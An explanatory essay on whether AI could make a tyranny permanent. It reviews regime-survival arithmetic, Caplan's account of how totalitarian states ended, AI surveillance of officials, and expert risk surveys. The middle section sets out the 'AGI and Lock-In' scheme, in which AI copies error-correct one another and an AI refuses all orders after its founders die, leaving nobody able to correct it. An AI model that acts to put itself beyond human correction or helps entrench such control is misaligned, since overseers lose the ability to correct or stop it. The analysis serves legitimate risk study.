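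If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Its median life, the age by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*).

| Yearly chance of falling | Median life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | practically zero |
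| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse would be extraordinarily secure, yet it would almost certainly collapse within 10,000 years. That is a short time compared with the billion years in Bostrom's cautious estimate of humanity's future. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse below one in a billion.

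The yearly risk doesn't have to stay constant, however. If it starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the regime has about a 47% chance of never falling. If the risk is instead 50% divided by the regime's age in years, it drops to 0.05% in the thousandth year, but that decline is too slow. The regime has a 1.8% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.06% chance of lasting a million, and its chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. A regime can last forever only if its risk falls so fast that the risks of all future years add up to a finite total.

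### How tyrannies have ended

Totalitarian regimes try to remake their people and control nearly every part of life. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer, though he admitted there were few cases to learn from.

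Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years because it lost a war. Caplan saw no serious domestic opposition once Hitler was dictator, and thought a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept Hitler in power for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because their successors were less committed. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and China became an ordinary dictatorship. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

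In Caplan's view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Poverty doesn't explain why it ended, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thought the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job.

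Many officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, to try to keep its next generation of leaders from losing faith too, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. It may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma.

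A tyrant could escape the dilemma if no free countries were left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no evidence that a better life was possible. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be almost as secure, since each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant countries.

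Ordinary dictatorships have lasted longer than totalitarian ones. Caplan explained that many of them provide reasonable prosperity, so their officials are only mildly discouraged when they travel abroad. A permanent tyranny might therefore look more like a comfortable police state than like Stalin's Russia.

### Which of these dangers AI could remove

AI surveillance most obviously reduces the danger of revolt, but Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without anything like Orwell's telescreens. He argued that the real threat to such a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's picture of a government that AI makes immune to overthrow, because a regime that can survive any popular revolt may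 still choose a leader who dismantles it.

A regime could use AI to watch its own officials more closely. According to the abstract of Hanson's *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021), a government falls when enough of the local military power coordinates a rebellion. A totalitarian government can therefore try to stop people, especially its officials, from discussing rebellion, for instance by controlling the news and planting spies. AI would make it easy to read every official's messages throughout a career. But an ambitious official who doubted the regime would expect this and write what the regime wanted to read. Gorbachev, for example, rose to the top by satisfying colleagues who had known him for years.

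Caplan thought future rulers might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out of the party. These would be much more intrusive than reading messages, and nobody knows whether they would work. An automated army would protect rulers more directly against a palace coup, because disloyal generals would have no soldiers to lead.

Succession is harder to solve. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter, Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". A reader replied that dynasties were spreading around the world. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, but an heir can change his mind as easily as any other successor. Caplan also thought that if medicine to prevent ageing had existed in the twentieth century, Stalin and Mao might still be in power.

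Obedient AI protects a ruler from other people, but it could make succession more dangerous for the regime, because the whole system depends more on what one person believes. An AI that does what the present ruler wants will also do what the next one wants. In Moscow in 1991, hardliners plotted against Gorbachev because they opposed his reforms. A reformer who inherited an obedient AI army and civil service wouldn't face that resistance, and could end the tyranny by giving new instructions.

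AI might also ease Caplan's dilemma. He assumed that a country's people need contact with foreigners to learn from them. But a tool in Karnofsky's narrow sense could search foreign research for useful engineering and leave out everything about life abroad. More capable AI could do research inside the closed country. Open countries would also have AI, and more people free to try out its ideas, so the closed country might still fall behind, but more slowly.

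Narrow tools could therefore lower several of the yearly risks that a regime faces. But they leave humans in charge, who still die and change their minds, so there is little reason to expect the total risk to fall towards zero.

### A goal that outlasts its founders

In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described how a regime might remove these risks as well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do at least the mental work that people can. They argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve complicated values exactly, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions or even trillions of years. They did not claim that anyone was likely to do this.

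Their mechanism works roughly like this:

1. The founders store their goals in digital form. Written rules can be ambiguous, so they might also store an AI that understands what the rules mean, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's mind.
2. The institution keeps many copies in different places, compares them regularly and repairs any that differ.
3. AI does the work of officials, judges and soldiers. When a case arises that the founders didn't foresee, the institution can start a fresh copy of the stored AI and ask it what they would have wanted.
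4. The working AIs check one another. If one begins to drift away from the goals, the others replace it with an earlier version.
5. The institution becomes too strong for outsiders to remove, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers helped to set it up.

Digital error correction makes the second step powerful. Suppose an institution has only one copy of a rule, with a 1% chance of corruption each year. The rule then has a median life of 69 years. Now suppose it has 11 copies that fail independently, and each year it replaces any that differ from the majority. The rule would change only if at least six copies were corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about 4 in 10 billion. Its median life rises to about 1.6 billion years.

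Human institutions have never had this kind of protection. A church or a court can preserve a text for centuries, but each generation reads it differently. An AI restarted from an old copy would read the text as it did when the founders stored that copy.

The calculation depends on the copies failing independently. Even a one-in-a-million chance each year of something corrupting all of them at once, such as a flaw in the software that compares them, would cut the median life to about 690,000 years. Error correction would also preserve any mistake the founders made when they chose the goals.

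The AI in this scheme is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Whether it is also a tool in the broad sense depends on who its operator is. It does what the founders want while they are alive, but after they die it has to refuse everyone else's orders to keep carrying out their wishes. Bostrom's word "sovereign" describes such a system better than "tool" does.

Engineers would also have to build an AI that not only obeys but understands a goal correctly and keeps to it for centuries, with nobody left who has the authority to correct it. If they failed, the result would be the more familiar catastrophe of a machine that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. Tool AI could still contribute by helping a tyrant take power and hold it for a few decades, which might be long enough to build the system that would make the tyranny permanent.

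### Foreign rivals and unforeseen events

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* doesn't consider such outcomes particularly likely. It argues that a regime trying to lock itself in would have to overcome serious technical challenges and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

The rest of the world is probably the greater obstacle. Bostrom suggested that one country, or a group of them, might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied in a note that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could monopolize the breakthrough for long enough. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are only months behind the best ones, which supports Caplan's argument, at least for now. An intelligence explosion could weaken it, because a few months might then be a very large lead.

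Rivals also have to be willing to act. North Korea is much poorer than South Korea, but it has nuclear weapons, and no country has tried to overthrow its government by force since it acquired them. Foreign rivals may therefore do more to stop a tyranny from spreading than to end it.

Caplan thought a world government was more likely to form peacefully over several centuries, as European countries have gradually joined together. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better against a totalitarian one. Caplan agreed that a world government would begin democratically, but he saw at least a modest chance that it would later become totalitarian, with no free countries left as a safety valve.

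A regime also can't prepare for every event that might end it. Totalitarian governments have been especially bad at noticing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it could still overlook a new disease or a fault in its own AI.

Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that AI advisers needn't be afraid of anyone, and that an advanced civilisation could survive most natural disasters. Both points are reasonable, but a regime can only be permanent if its yearly risk of collapse is extremely small. If unforeseen events added a yearly risk of only 0.1%, the regime's median life would be back to 693 years, even if it had eliminated every other risk. Caplan observed that "avoid all change" is an easy rule for a regime to follow, but a society that follows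 it can't invent defences against new threats.

### Whether civilisation could recover from a collapse

If global systems became too complex to manage and broke down, the damage would be permanent only if nobody could rebuild them. In 2002 Bostrom was unsure whether anyone could. He worried about the shortage of easily mined fuel and about how vulnerable a primitive society might be to extinction, but noted that good records of past technology would make it easier to start again.

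He sounded more hopeful in 2023, when he told Read that civilisations and empires have come and gone, and that another might rise hundreds or thousands of years after the present one collapses. He concluded that many collapses might not be existential catastrophes.

The historical record offers limited reassurance about recovery from a worldwide collapse, because earlier collapses were regional. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the empire ruled from Constantinople survived, and cities in China and elsewhere kept up their own learning, so people in western Europe could later learn from their neighbours. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no surviving society to learn from.

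A collapse would probably leave many survivors. If a disaster killed 99% of eight billion people, 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived around 1000 BC. They would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, and they could take metal from ruined buildings instead of mining it. Recovery would be less likely if people had come to depend on AI for practical knowledge, since a language model is useless without electricity and working chips. Printed manuals and people with practical skills would make recovery more likely.

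Civilisation might also have to recover more than once. Manheim argued that civilisation becomes fragile as technology develops, so a rebuilt civilisation could collapse for the same reason. If each collapse had a 90% chance of ending in recovery, the chance of recovering from seven in a row would be about 48%.

Gradual disempowerment could become permanent without a collapse. Bostrom thought that the slow evolutionary loss he called a whimper might be impossible to stop once it had begun. Competition between AI-run companies might disempower people in this way. But no institution would be protecting the result, and a changing economy could give people new opportunities to regain influence. The loss would be permanent only if people no longer had enough money, knowledge or legal power to take those opportunities.

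### What the estimates measure

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. He also gave four estimates that depended on what else happened.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition, given everything he knew | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it | 3% |
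| The same technology exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't decrease in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of 250, so his answer depends mainly on whether a world government forms. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of world government. According to Econlib (2008), he concluded from this that people who turn to world government to handle other global catastrophic risks could be making a worse one more likely.

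None of Caplan's conditions concerns AI, and he called his answer guesswork. A government that lasted 1,000 years and then fell would count toward his estimate, though it would not be permanent. His question also leaves out permanent dictatorships that aren't totalitarian.

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 AI experts a very different question between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those on which they claimed relevant knowledge. 80 experts claimed relevant knowledge of "power centralization".

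The survey defined this risk as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they gave catastrophic harm 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%) if governments and organisations continued as they were, and 11% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

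These figures cover a range of catastrophic harms, not only permanent tyranny. A harm could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or cost at least $100 billion, which is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" was one of several other examples, and nobody asked the experts how much of the 18% was for lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be much worse than a million deaths, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

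Estimates can vary enormously with the threshold used to define a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set it at a figure such as 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, according to the same study. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over 1,000 years, comes to about 0.026% for any five-year period. The panel's 18% is 700 times as high, but the two numbers describe different events, so the gap doesn't mean the panel was 700 times as worried.

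The confidence interval shows only how much the average might vary with another group of similar experts, and the whole group could be wrong. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. His figure covers every cause, from engineered viruses to asteroids, and he called it a subjective opinion. He also warned of a "good-story bias", which makes people overestimate dangers they know from films and novels. Readers of *1984* may therefore find a surveillance state easier to believe in than an economy that slowly stops needing people, regardless of which is more likely.

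Such numbers are most useful for comparing one person's judgements with each other. Caplan's estimates show that he feared political unification far more than any particular invention, which would be hard to tell from the word "serious". He also has to revise them if the world moves towards a single government. But nobody can check a forecast about the next 2,000 years, and there are no past cases from which to calculate how often permanent world tyrannies occur. Researchers will be able to compare some of the panel's answers with events in 2030, though they may find it hard to decide which harms AI caused.

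### Why people disagree about the risk

More surveys would not necessarily narrow the disagreement, because people disagree about how the world works. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to analyse guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models extracted each conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged.

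The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI and classified 82% as having contradictory conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, a view similar to Caplan's.

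Koçak and colleagues found that the dispute about jobs is more mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will correct itself without government action. They also disagree about values, such as whether a change that benefits people on average can be justified if it reduces stability.

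The evidence comes from one podcast, whose guests often discuss machines that escape human control, so it may apply less well to arguments about obedient AI. The analysis also covers only what the guests said, which may differ from their real reasons. Still, a permanent tyranny would depend on the premises they dispute. Lock-in by a single country becomes less likely if leading AI continues to spread within months. If one developer gains a lead of several years and keeps it, one of LeCun and Caplan's main reasons for reassurance will no longer hold.
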